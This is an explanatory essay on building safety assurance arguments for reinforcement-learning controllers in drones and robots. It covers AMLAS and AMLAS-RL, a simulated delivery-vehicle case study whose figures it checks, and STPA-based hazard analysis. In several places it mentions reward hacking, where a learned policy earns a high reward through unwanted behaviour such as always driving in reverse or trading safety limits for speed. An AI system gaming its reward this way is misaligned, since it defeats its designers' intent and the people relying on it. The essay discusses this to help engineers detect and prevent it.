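# Assurance Arguments for Reinforcement-Learning Controllers in Physical Systems

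## Why assurance methods for supervised learning fit learned controllers poorly

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Engineers use it to build controllers for drones, road vehicles, wheeled robots and energy systems, often because nobody can model the machine and its surroundings well enough to design the controller by hand. Before such a controller goes into service, its makers have to show that it is acceptably safe. The most developed methods for showing this about a machine-learning component come from work on supervised learning, in which a program, such as the object detector in a self-driving car, learns from examples that people supply with the right answers. A controller that has learned from reward differs from a detector in several ways, most of which affect what can count as evidence of safety.

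### How a controller learns from reward

At each discrete step of the control loop, the controller reads the state of the system (such as a drone's position, velocity and battery charge) and outputs an action, such as four motor speeds. The system then moves to a new state according to its physics. During training, a reward function also scores each step. The learned rule that maps states to actions is called the policy. The policy and the physical system form a closed loop because each affects what the other does next.

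The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. A drone's position without its velocity would not do. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Training looks for a policy with a high expected discounted return:

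$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The discount also keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite. The tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that if every reward lies between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, that limit is 100.

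A policy usually starts out bad. The learning algorithm runs it, records the states, actions and rewards, and adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more likely, then repeats the process. Training takes a very large number of steps, and many of the early ones would wreck a real machine. Developers of controllers for physical systems therefore typically train in a simulator, a program that computes the next state from a state and an action. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) describe this practice in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* and add that some fine-tuning on the real machine may follow, because simulators never match reality exactly.

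After training, developers can either install a frozen policy, whose parameters no longer change, or let the policy keep learning in service. The choice matters greatly for assurance because test results for a frozen policy still describe the policy in service, while a policy that keeps learning soon differs from the one that was tested. The difficulties below arise even for a frozen policy.

### What an assurance argument contains

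An assurance argument is a structured set of claims, assumptions and evidence supporting the conclusion that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers in nuclear power, rail, defence and air traffic control have long used such arguments, usually calling them "safety cases". *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) follows an international standard in defining assurance as good reason to be confident that a claim is or will be true.

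For a drone that lands on rooftop pads, the top claim might be that its landing controller meets its safety requirements in winds up to 10 metres per second. The context of the claim includes a description of the drone, the pads and the weather. The strategy is how the argument divides the claim, for instance into one sub-claim per requirement. Evidence, such as records of touchdown speed from flight tests, supports the sub-claims. Many industries draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard graphical language that also has symbols for assumptions and justifications. The description of the weather may be wrong, the flight records may be unreliable, or the top claim may not follow from the sub-claims. Burton and Herd treat each of these as a separate source of doubt that needs its own supporting argument.

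In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues warn that a safety case may reinforce its writers' bias because it is built to affirm claims. Under their own framework, developers must answer questions and give evidence for each answer.

For machine-learning components, the most detailed method of building a safety case is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York published as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages:

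1. Safety assurance scoping: engineers take the safety requirements of the whole system and allocate some of them to the learned component, in terms that do not depend on the technology inside it.
2. Safety requirements assurance: they translate the allocated requirements into measurable ones for the model's performance and robustness.
3. Data management: they specify what the data must be like and assemble separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
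4. Model learning: developers train candidate models, log their design decisions and pick a model using the internal test data.
5. Model verification: people sufficiently independent of the developers check the model on data the developers have not seen, and by mathematical proof where that is feasible.
6. Model deployment: engineers integrate the model into the system, test it there and arrange to monitor it in operation.

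Each stage ends with a template argument, which the engineers fill in with evidence from that stage. Together, the completed templates make up the component's safety case. The process is iterative, so the team may have to return to the data or the requirements if a check fails in stage 5.

Hawkins and colleagues said they focused primarily on off-line supervised learning, but thought reinforcement learning might benefit too, particularly from the guidance on safety requirements and data management. Four years later, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) still listed reinforcement learning among the techniques for which AMLAS needs extending. The paper reports one application of AMLAS to reinforcement learning, the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis patients. Scoping and setting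 requirements were a significant challenge, and clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatment scenarios were unsafe. Imrie and colleagues, also at York, say that AMLAS "does not directly apply" to reinforcement learning.

### Where the supervised pattern stops working

The most obvious gap is the missing data set. Supervised learning starts from inputs paired with labels, and the model has to approximate the unknown function that links them. In the worked example of Paterson and colleagues, a detector learns to find stop signs in camera images on which people have drawn boxes. Much of the assurance work in stage 3 examines those images, checking, for example, whether each box encloses the whole sign and whether there are enough pictures in heavy rain. The drone's landing controller has no such collection behind it. Its training data are sequences of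 states, actions and rewards generated as the policy flew around a simulator, and a second training run would produce different ones. An assessor can examine the process that generates the data, which includes the simulator, the range of starting positions and the rules for exploration. Imrie and colleagues therefore replace the data sets of stage 3 with plans for training, testing and verification.

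Adding labels, for instance by asking an expert pilot for the right action in each recorded state, may not close the gap, because a state often has no single right action. A drone flying towards a mast can pass it on the left or on the right, and at a distance either command is fine. A policy that alternates between left and right at every step flies into the mast, although each command matches what some competent pilot would have done. Imrie and colleagues attribute the general problem to stakeholders usually not knowing how states and actions relate, which is what they want the learner to find out. They conclude that assessors should analyse sequences of steps, because safe behaviour is hard to define for individual state-action pairs.

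The safety requirements for supervised models and learned controllers also differ. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues require a correct detection in 95% of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres, which a tester can check frame by frame. Imrie and colleagues require that a small delivery vehicle spend no more than 20 timesteps in an unsafe zone. Whether a timestep in the zone breaks this requirement depends on how many came before it. A requirement of this kind applies to a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions in one run, so a test on isolated states would never detect a violation.

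Repetition also makes up for errors less well in a controller than in a classifier. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that must be 80% accurate, in a car that uses the majority result over a series of frames. If errors were independent, a majority of five frames would be right about 94% of the time. A controller acts on the world at every step, so correct outputs later can't undo a collision caused by an earlier error.

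Those actions also affect what the controller sees next. A stop sign's position does not depend on the detector's output, although the car's view of the sign changes a little if the car brakes. But a landing controller that drifts to the left will encounter more states on the left of the pad. A policy's state-visitation distribution, which is how often it visits each state, therefore depends partly on the policy itself, and evidence from one set of states may be of little use for assessing the policy in the states it actually reaches.

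Research on imitation learning shows how serious this can be, even though the setting favors supervised methods because an expert's recorded actions serve as labels. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes two errors: how much the learner's actions differ from the expert's on states from the expert's demonstrations, and how far the learner's trajectory strays once the learner is in control. In some problems the second error is exponentially larger than the first. The paper links this to stability in the control engineer's sense, meaning how sensitive the system is to small disturbances. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves, for a constructed family of problems, a bound on the deviation that grows by a factor of 17/16 with each step, up to a ceiling. Over a hundred steps,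 the bound grows by a factor of about 430 if it does not reach the ceiling.

A worst-case construction does not show that ordinary robots behave like this, and a newer experimental study suggests a milder problem. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examines how many actions a robot should carry out before its policy reads the state again, and whether compounding errors explain the best number. The experimenters tried several remedies for compounding errors, including HG-DAgger, in which an expert supplies corrections in situations the learner has got itself into, but these changed the best number only modestly. Whether the expert's own actions depended on the present state alone or also on the past mattered more. Compounding errors did occur in these experiments, but they did not explain success rates by themselves.

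A policy trained by reinforcement learning trains on states it reaches itself, so it avoids the mismatch in imitation learning between the states the expert visited and those the imitator visits. Verifying the policy on a fixed set of recorded states brings back a similar mismatch, because those states came from an earlier policy, a human pilot or an engineer's guess. Every retraining also changes which states the policy visits.

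The reward function creates a further difficulty because, unlike the loss in supervised learning, it does not measure distance from labels that define the correct output. It is a second specification alongside the safety requirements, and nothing guarantees that the two agree. Suppose the reward for a courier drone deducts 1 point per second of flight and 100 points for passing too close to another aircraft. A route that saves 3 seconds and raises the chance of a close pass by two percentage points gains 3 points and loses 2 on average. Training will favour that route even if it breaks the limit on close passes. Discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ also reduces a penalty 500 steps away to less than 1% of its full value, although the safety requirement is equally strict throughout the flight. A policy can also score well through behaviour that its designers did not want, which is known as reward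 hacking. A high return is therefore poor evidence of safety, and the safety team has to measure compliance with the requirements separately.

Finally, learning from reward means trying bad actions. An image classifier can make millions of mistakes in training without harming anyone, but a walking robot that trains in the real world has to fall, or nearly fall, before the algorithm has any data on what leads to a fall. Falls in a simulator do no damage, but developers may still need the policy to explore states there that it must never enter in service. Imrie and colleagues let training episodes run for 500 steps, twice as long as the vehicle's energy would last, so that the policy would explore more. The objectives of AMLAS's model learning stage cover the trained model but not harm during training. Stage 6 also fits poorly if the policy keeps learning in service, because Hawkins and colleagues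 want engineers to repeat the deployment process for every update of the component. That is feasible when updates come every few months, but not when they come every few seconds.

### From a single action to a whole run

A small calculation shows how little a good score on single actions can mean. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real controller. Suppose that 99.9% of a controller's actions are acceptable and that a run lasts 500 steps. If each step carries the same risk, independently of the others, the chance of a run without a single unacceptable action is

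$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

If a controller had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of taking an unacceptable action at each step, about four in ten 500-step runs would contain at least one such action. At ten decisions per second, a run of 500 steps lasts only 50 seconds. To have a 99% chance of completing that run without an unacceptable action, the controller could take one only about once in 50,000 steps.

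The independence assumption is false for almost any physical system. A tenth of a second after a mistake, the drone is in nearly the same state, so a policy that got the first step wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. Wind, sensor faults and payload also persist through a run. If a controller never errs in calm air, one run in ten takes place in gusts, and 1% of its actions in gusts are unacceptable, then on average 99.9% of its actions are still acceptable. About 90% of all its runs are clean, compared with 61% under independence, but in gusty weather fewer than one run in a hundred is clean. The average alone can't distinguish this controller from one whose errors are independent.

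A per-step score of 99.9% implies an average of half an unacceptable action per 500-step run, but the share of runs with no unacceptable actions can be anywhere from 50% to 99.9%. It is 50% if no run contains more than one such action, and 99.9% if one run in a thousand goes wrong at every step and the rest are clean. This range assumes that the score comes from the policy's own runs. It does not hold for a score from a fixed set of recorded states, because one mistake can carry the drone into states that the recordings never covered, where its error rate may be far higher.

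The number of unacceptable actions also does not measure how much harm they do. A drone that tilts the wrong way for a tenth of a second at a height of 50 metres in open air drifts slightly and recovers, but the same tilt half a metre from a wall can end in a crash. The seriousness of an error depends on whether some later sequence of actions can still bring the system back to safety and whether the policy will output that sequence. Both depend on the dynamics and on the rest of the policy, so the action alone is not enough to judge the error. A series of individually reasonable actions can also be unsafe. The delivery vehicle can take 500 such steps and still spend 21 of them in an unsafe zone.

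### What carries over unchanged

The parts of AMLAS that concern the system around the component need almost no change for a learned controller. Stage 1 works from hazards, the operating domain and the system's architecture, and deliberately ignores what type of technology the component will use. Imrie and colleagues adopt it unchanged. Engineers still have to decide which of the drone's safety requirements the landing controller must meet and which fall to other components. Hawkins and colleagues note that a conventional component providing redundancy can reduce the assurance required of the learned one, and this applies equally when the learned component is a controller backed by a simple altitude limiter.

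Traceability carries over too. Paterson and colleagues see it as a strength of AMLAS that engineers must link each requirement on the model to a system requirement, and each system requirement to a hazard. For the landing drone, the chain might link the hazard of injuring a person on the roof to a ban on descending while anyone stands on the pad, and that ban to simulated landings with people walking across the pad. These simulations differ from a test set of photographs, but an assessor can follow the chain in the same way.

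Independent verification also serves the same purpose for learned controllers. Hawkins and colleagues insist on hiding the verification data from the developers, who might otherwise fix the specific failures in it but not the wider class. With a controller, the verification team has to hide scenarios and starting states instead of images. In the delivery-vehicle example, the verifiers start some runs with the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from an obstacle. Developers who knew this could add those starts to the training, and the vehicle might then pass the test but still do badly when it approaches an obstacle at speed from further away.

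## Building the argument in stages: AMLAS-RL and its vehicle example

In July 2025, Imrie and colleagues published AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS for controllers that learn from reward. It keeps the six stages in the same order, and each stage still ends with a template argument for the engineers to fill in. The largest change is in stage 3, where three plans replace the three data sets. Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle, from hazard analysis to verification. During verification, the vehicle does badly in missions that start near an obstacle, and the team has to return to an earlier stage. The published figures are detailed enough to check against the vehicle's safety requirements, and they support some requirements much better than others.

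### What changes at each stage

| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs | Change from AMLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the learned component | Requirements allocated to the controller | None |
| 2. Safety requirements assurance | Allocated requirements | Requirements on the policy | Overlap with the system's own requirements |
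| 3. Data management | Requirements on the policy | Data requirements and their justification; training, internal test and verification plans | Plans instead of data sets |
| 4. Model learning | Requirements on the policy; training and internal test plans | Policy, development log, internal test results | Reward function recorded in the log |
| 5. Model verification | Requirements on the policy; verification plan; policy | Verification results and log | Tests follow the plan and look for reward hacking |
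| 6. Model deployment | System requirements and descriptions; policy; operational scenarios | Integration test results; log of erroneous behaviour | Log covers sequences of states |

Stage 2 of AMLAS mostly translates requirements on the whole system into requirements on the learned component. Hawkins and colleagues start from a requirement that a car identify pedestrians near a crossing, and end with a requirement that the boxes the detector draws be no more than 10% larger than the smallest box that would enclose the pedestrian. A learned controller needs less translation because its output directly determines how the machine behaves, and the more of the machine it controls, the less translation it needs. If a policy drives the whole car, the requirements on it are nearly the same as those on the car, whereas a policy that only steers shares responsibility for most of the car's requirements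 with whatever controls the speed.

The safety team also has a new task in Stage 2, which is to mark any requirement that conflicts with the controller's main goal, since training for that goal may push the policy towards violations. The developers then know early that they must deal with these violations. They can subtract a penalty from the reward for each one or model the problem as a constrained MDP, in which the policy must also keep the expected total cost of violations below a set limit.

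For stage 3, Imrie and colleagues keep the four properties that AMLAS requires of data but apply them to the source of the states, usually a simulator. Relevance now means that the simulated sensor readings match those of the deployed machine. Accuracy, which for images mostly means correct labels, now means fidelity to the real dynamics. Completeness requires the simulator to cover the operating domain adequately. Balance depends on the training plan, which should encourage the learner to explore and to revisit states where appropriate.

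The training plan specifies the simulator, how episodes start and end, how the policy perceives states and carries out actions, and how the developers will track progress. The internal test plan sets out how the same developers will evaluate what they have trained. An independent team writes the verification plan, which focuses on whether and when the policy fails, and the developers have no access to it while they build the system. AMLAS labels its development data, internal test data and verification data N, O and P. AMLAS-RL gives those letters to the three plans, which replace the data sets in the later stages.

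An assessor can read a training plan before training starts, but can check less in it than in a finished data set. Hawkins and colleagues describe a collection of road-sign images covering 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and a systematic check will find the ones with no images. An assessor can't check a training plan this way, because the states that training visits depend on the policy as it develops. A team could log those states and look for gaps afterwards. Imrie and colleagues require developers to record how learning progresses, but they describe no such check.

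The written procedure for Stage 4 changes little, but it now includes designing the reward function. Developers may train several candidate policies, each with a different reward function, and choose between them by how well they meet the safety requirements in internal tests. If no candidate meets the requirements, the team returns to an earlier stage. The log must include the reward function, which helps the team investigate any reward hacking. Reward hacking may occur because the safety requirements were too vague or too narrow for the developers to write a good reward function.

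For stage 5, Hawkins and colleagues require at least one test or mathematical proof to verify each safety requirement. Imrie and colleagues add that the verifiers should put the policy in potentially unsafe situations and use measures specific to the problem. They also recommend trying to build a formal model of the controlled system, even if it turns out too crude to prove anything, because building one makes the team explore the problem.

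At stage 6, engineers keep a log of erroneous behaviour so that they can design the rest of the system to cope with it. For a pedestrian detector, a typical entry would be a person the detector briefly missed. The log for a controller has to hold sequences of states, and the engineers may need analysis methods that cover a longer period of time.

### The delivery vehicle and its requirements

The example vehicle has two driven wheels, and the policy sets the speed of each separately. The vehicle has to reach a goal in an area with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The zones stand for anything that might gradually harm the cargo, such as radiation or magnetism. Driving through one does no immediate damage, but a collision with the obstacle ends the mission. The vehicle, the goal, the obstacle and the zones all start in random places.

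The policy receives readings from three sets of range sensors, one for the goal, one for the unsafe zones and one for the obstacle. Each set has 16 sensors spaced 22.5 degrees apart, so the policy receives 48 numbers at every timestep. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep whatever it does, which limits a mission to 250 timesteps.

Stage 1 produces three safety requirements:

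- The vehicle reaches the goal with energy left with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It does not spend more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones.
- It collides with the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

The 60% figure comes from domain knowledge. The 20-step limit comes from a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured search for ways a system could deviate from its intended behaviour. The study found that a total of around 20 timesteps or more in the zones could put the cargo at substantial risk. Collisions can also endanger the staff who retrieve damaged vehicles. The published wording of the collision requirement is garbled, but the formal version that the verifiers use makes the 10% limit clear.

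The policy has complete control of the vehicle, so the three requirements need no translation in stage 2. The safety team tells the developers that the 20-step limit and the collision limit conflict with the aim of reaching the goal.

### Training and testing the policy

The developers train the policy in Safety-Gymnasium, a simulator for research on safe reinforcement learning. Its documentation page, *Goal*, describes a standard navigation task whose level 1 has eight hazards, one vase and 48 range readings. This matches the vehicle's surroundings, and Imrie and colleagues call the obstacle a "vase" in one of their tables. Touching the vase carries no penalty in the standard task, but for the delivery vehicle a collision carries a penalty and ends the episode.

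Imrie and colleagues say that the simulator can perfectly capture the vehicle's dynamics and its environment. This claim is easy to grant here because the example has no world outside the simulation, but it would be much harder to defend for a real vehicle. Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* explains that each simulated sensor set detects only one class of object. A laser scanner on a real robot measures the distance to whatever surface its beam hits, and it could not measure the distance to a patch of radiation.

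Under the training plan, the simulator places every object uniformly at random. An episode ends when the vehicle reaches the goal, hits the obstacle or has run for 500 timesteps. The developers initially plan 500 episodes, or at most 250,000 timesteps. They record the total reward, arrivals, collisions and time in unsafe zones, and use these records to decide whether to test the policy, train it further or start again.

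The vehicle example uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) as its learning algorithm because it suits continuous states and actions. DDPG trains two neural networks. The critic network estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. The actor network is the policy, and DDPG adjusts it to output actions with higher estimated returns.

The reward at each timestep is proportional to how much closer the vehicle has come to the goal, minus any penalty:

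$$R_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) - p_t$$

Here $D_t$ is the distance to the goal, $\beta$ is a constant and $p_t$ is the penalty, which is 0.1 in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. One collision therefore carries the same penalty as 100 timesteps in an unsafe zone. The published equation subtracts penalties that are already negative, so a collision would raise the reward by 10. Imrie and colleagues describe the penalties as a deterrent, so this is probably a notation error, and the formula above follows their description. The standard Safety-Gymnasium task uses the same distance term but adds a bonus for reaching the goal, which the published vehicle formula omits.

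After training, the developers run 1,000 trials with randomly placed objects. The average results appear to meet all three requirements, so they hand the policy to the verification team.

The verifiers begin with 500 random trials of their own, then run 250 in which the vehicle starts 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Finally, they run 5,000 more to build a discrete-time Markov chain, a simplified model that moves between a limited number of states with fixed probabilities. Each state records the remaining energy, the distance to the obstacle, the distance to the unsafe zones, and the vehicle's status (travelling outside a zone, travelling inside one, collided or arrived). The verifiers estimate the transition probabilities from the trials and use the program PRISM to calculate how often the chain reaches the goal or a collision.

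| Measure | Requirement | Internal test (1,000 trials) | Random starts (500 trials) | Starts near the obstacle (250 trials) | Markov chain (from 5,000 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Mean timesteps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 in a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided with the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

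The results from random starts and from the Markov chain resemble the internal results, and Imrie and colleagues interpret them as also showing that the vehicle complies. However, when the vehicle starts near the obstacle, its success rate falls below 60% and its average time in unsafe zones rises above 20 timesteps. They conclude that the policy does not meet those two requirements in this situation and advise the team to return to stage 3 and reconsider all three plans.

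They do not report a second round. The verifiers would need new hidden scenarios for it, because the developers would by then know about the near-obstacle starts.

Stage 6 therefore remains hypothetical for this vehicle. Imrie and colleagues explain that engineers would observe whole delivery missions, including what happens before and after the drive, and record the sequence of events whenever the vehicle crashed or entered an unsafe zone. The engineers would also look for reward hacking. For example, a policy might have learned to always drive in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how the vehicle carries its cargo. If the developers used the log to trace a fault to a particular state and action, they might add a shield, which replaces unsafe actions with safe ones.

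### Checking the results against the requirements

The evidence for the 20-step limit is the weakest because the requirement concerns each mission and the results are averages over missions. An average of 15.94 is compatible with every mission staying within the limit. It is also compatible with most missions breaking it. Markov's inequality gives the upper bound. If $X$ is the number of timesteps a mission spends in unsafe zones, it can't be negative, so

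$$P(X \ge 21) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[X]}{21} = \frac{15.94}{21} \approx 0.76$$

Up to 76% of missions could therefore have exceeded the limit, if each of those missions spent exactly 21 timesteps in the zones and the rest spent none. Nothing suggests that the real distribution looked like that, but the other figures do suggest that missions varied a great deal. In the internal test, successful missions ended with an average of 161 units of energy, so they took about 89 timesteps on average. Roughly 60% of missions succeeded and 8% ended in a collision, which leaves about 32% in which the vehicle used up all 250 timesteps without arriving. Imrie and colleagues do not say where those vehicles spent their time. If one mission in six had been stuck in a zone for 96 timesteps and the others had never entered one, the average would still have been 16.

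The near-obstacle average of 23.48 shows that some missions broke the limit of 20, but not how many. Because no mission can last longer than 250 timesteps, at least four of the 250 missions must have broken it, and all of them could have.

The Markov chain does not fill this gap. The verifiers used it to calculate another average, 17.52 timesteps, and its states include no count of the time already spent in unsafe zones. Adding such a count would let PRISM calculate the probability of exceeding 20 timesteps. More simply, the simulator can record the time in unsafe zones for every trial, so the team could report the share of trials above 20. The team would also have to decide what share is acceptable, since this requirement, unlike the other two, specifies no probability.

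A related problem is that the policy's only inputs are the 48 current range readings, which include neither the remaining energy nor the number of timesteps already spent in unsafe zones. A vehicle that has used 19 of its 20 permitted timesteps therefore acts exactly like one that has used none if their sensor readings are the same. The policy could still keep to the limit by avoiding the zones almost entirely, but it cannot save its allowance for the missions that need it.

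The success-rate test does measure what the requirement specifies, but the margin is tiny. The internal result is 0.2 percentage points above the 60% threshold, while the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) for 1,000 trials is about 1.5 points. A policy with a true success rate of 59% would score 60% or better in roughly a quarter of such tests. The other two passing results are also less than one standard error above 60%. The near-obstacle failure is just as uncertain, since the vehicle succeeded in 144 of 250 trials and needed 150 to pass.

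The evidence is strongest for the collision limit. With random starts, the vehicle hit the obstacle in 27 of the verifiers' 500 trials, far fewer than the 50 allowed. Near the obstacle, it did so in 19 of 250 trials, which meets the limit of 25, but not conclusively. The internal figure of 7.56% must contain an error, because it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials, which is not a whole number.

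The formal version of the requirements has a misprint too. The published definition of the Markov chain's states uses $m=2$ for a collision and $m=3$ for arrival at the goal. The properties for PRISM to check are

$$\mathcal{P}[m=2] \ge 0.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{P}[m=3] \le 0.1$$

Read literally, the two formal properties require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions and to arrive in no more than 10%. Imrie and colleagues explain the first as the success requirement and the second as the collision limit, so they evidently swapped the two labels in either the properties or the explanation. The results of 60.4% and 5.8% are close to the test results for arrivals and collisions, which suggests that the calculation used the right labels, though only the code could confirm this. Hawkins and colleagues require a written justification that each formal property represents the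 safety requirement behind it, and reviewing that justification would be a good opportunity to catch such a mistake.

### How much the near-obstacle trials count

The success requirement sets a probability of 0.6 but doesn't specify which missions it covers. If it covers all missions with randomly placed objects, the near-obstacle result barely affects it, because few missions start there. The standard Safety-Gymnasium task places objects uniformly in a square with sides of 3 units. If the vehicle example uses the same square, the ring between 0.2 and 0.3 units from the obstacle covers about 1.7% of it. A success rate 3.2 percentage points lower in 1.7% of missions reduces the overall rate by about 0.05 points. If the requirement applies separately to each kind of start, the vehicle misses it near the obstacle, at least on the measured rate. Imrie and colleagues' verdict implies this stricter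 reading, which makes better sense for safety but would have to be written into the requirement.

The same calculation may help explain why the vehicle does worse there. At 1.7%, only about nine of the 500 training episodes would have started in the ring. There may have been fewer, because Safety-Gymnasium can keep a minimum distance between objects when it places them, and a large enough distance would rule out such starts. The vehicle may also drive through the ring after starting elsewhere, but the collision penalty teaches the policy to stay away from the obstacle, so the vehicle gets less practice at close range as the policy learns this.

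The reward function affects the balance and completeness of the training data. Under AMLAS-RL, developers settle the requirements for balance and completeness in stage 3 and design the reward function in stage 4. If they double the collision penalty, the learner may visit quite different states even though the training plan stays the same. Imrie and colleagues recognise that the two stages overlap and leave the problem to future work. Until someone solves it, a team that changes the reward function would be wise to repeat the stage 3 data checks.

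### The missing argument and the missing robot

Imrie and colleagues present the vehicle's requirements, plans and results, but no completed argument. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous. The AMLAS template for stage 3 does not fit AMLAS-RL. Its top claim is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient, and it refers to the three data sets. AMLAS-RL replaces these data sets with plans, so the claim needs new wording and probably new evidence, such as a record of the states reached in training. Imrie and colleagues do not provide a revised template.

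The verification template would be easier to use, and filling it in would have exposed the problem with the 20-step limit. It starts with the claim that the policy meets a particular requirement. Engineers must then argue that the verification was independent of development and that tests, formal methods or both support the claim. For the vehicle, the claim would be "the policy spends no more than 20 timesteps per mission in unsafe zones", and the evidence would be an average of 15.51 timesteps. A reviewer would easily see that this average doesn't show that every mission stays within the limit. The template also requires evidence that the test environment is sufficiently representative of the system in operation, so the engineers would have to justify relying on the simulator.

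Imrie and colleagues next planned to repeat the case on a physical robot. They would keep the same task, train the policy in the Gazebo simulator, and then run it on a wheeled research robot such as the Husky. This would test the claims about relevance and accuracy that they could take for granted in the simulated example. Hawkins and colleagues had already warned that a robot that maps its surroundings can give very different results in Gazebo and in the real world, partly because simulators often neglect sensor noise such as laser reflections.

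No results from the Husky seem to have appeared by December 2026, but the York group has some experience with learned controllers on hardware. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, June 2025) describes a project on an industrial robot arm that handles objects in a mock-up of a glovebox, a sealed enclosure for working with radioactive material. The team built the arm's workspace both in the laboratory and in the Gazebo simulator, and applied AMLAS to the training and deployment of the controller. As evidence for the simulator, they proposed the accuracy of its physics engine and its similarity to the real set-up. They gave no test results and said they aimed to carry out a fuller round of AMLAS in the following months.

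Other researchers had earlier written a safety case for a learned controller on a small physical car, the Quanser QCar. According to Imrie and colleagues, that work applied only three AMLAS stages, and only after the controller existed. In August 2026, York's web page on the method, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offered no edition for reinforcement learning. Its three example applications were a satellite system that detects wildfires, an emergency brake for cars, and the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning but does not control a machine.

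## Finding hazards and writing requirements for whole trajectories

The delivery vehicle's 20-step limit came from a hazard study, but the vehicle's makers checked it with averages, which could not show whether any single mission complied. A safety team can fail by overlooking a hazard or by wording a requirement in a way that its tests cannot check.

### Hazard analysis without modules

Engineers traditionally look for hazards by breaking a control system into components. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to the component failures that could combine to cause it, while failure modes and effects analysis works forward from each component's possible failures to their effects. Both suit conventional drone software, which has separate modules for navigation, stability and obstacle avoidance. A learned policy may do all three jobs in one neural network, so engineers have no separate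 modules to examine.

Alternatively, a team can look for hazards by starting from the policy's outputs. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, distinguish between whether an output is accurate and whether it is hazardous. For a policy, "accurate" means the action maximises the reward. In their example, an unmanned aircraft has learned to bank left to avoid collisions, which works in many situations. If another aircraft suddenly appears head-on at short range, the rules of the air require both to bank right, so a left turn could be catastrophic. A team that looked only for departures from the reward-maximising action would miss this hazard.

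System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also works without a view of the controller's internals. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, treat safety as a control problem, because a system can reach a dangerous state while every component works as designed. The method has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses to prevent, such as injury, and the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint: "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation".
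2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and machines command which others and what feedback each receives.
3. For each command, they look for contexts in which it is unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They work out why a controller might act unsafely, and why a safe command might have no effect.

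A neural network fits into this diagram as a single box. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, found that every study they surveyed stopped at the level of whole components, and that most covered only operation after deployment. The difficulty comes in step 4, because analysts can't read a network's weights to find out why it might brake late, as they can with a conventional braking algorithm.

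### How RL-STPA replaces inspection with experiments

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, April 2026) adapts STPA so that analysts look for the causes of unsafe actions by experiment. The first step stays the same, but in the second, analysts divide the mission into phases instead of drawing a control structure. They can divide it by time, by expert judgment, or by grouping states in which the network's internal activations are similar. Developers still train one policy on the whole mission, but they test it on each phase separately and can score each phase with its own formula.

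The analysts then name the unsafe actions in each phase. They treat obstacle avoidance as an action and judge from the flight path whether it happened, because a drone's policy never outputs an "avoid the obstacle" command. The published list has four entries for this phase: no avoidance near an obstacle, avoidance with no obstacle present, avoidance too late, and avoidance too weak to keep a safe distance. A tester would need numbers for "too late" and "too weak", such as the distance from a tree at which the drone must have begun to turn.

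To find out when these actions occur, the team disturbs the policy's surroundings. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose:

- sensor noise, delays of up to five frames, and loss of up to half the field of view
- actuator noise and lags of up to five timesteps
- wind of up to 40 miles per hour, fog and moving obstacles

Trying every combination is impractical. Five settings for each of these eight factors would give 390,625 combinations, or about 7.8 million flights at 20 flights per combination. The method therefore samples mainly from critical regions, which analysts must identify first.

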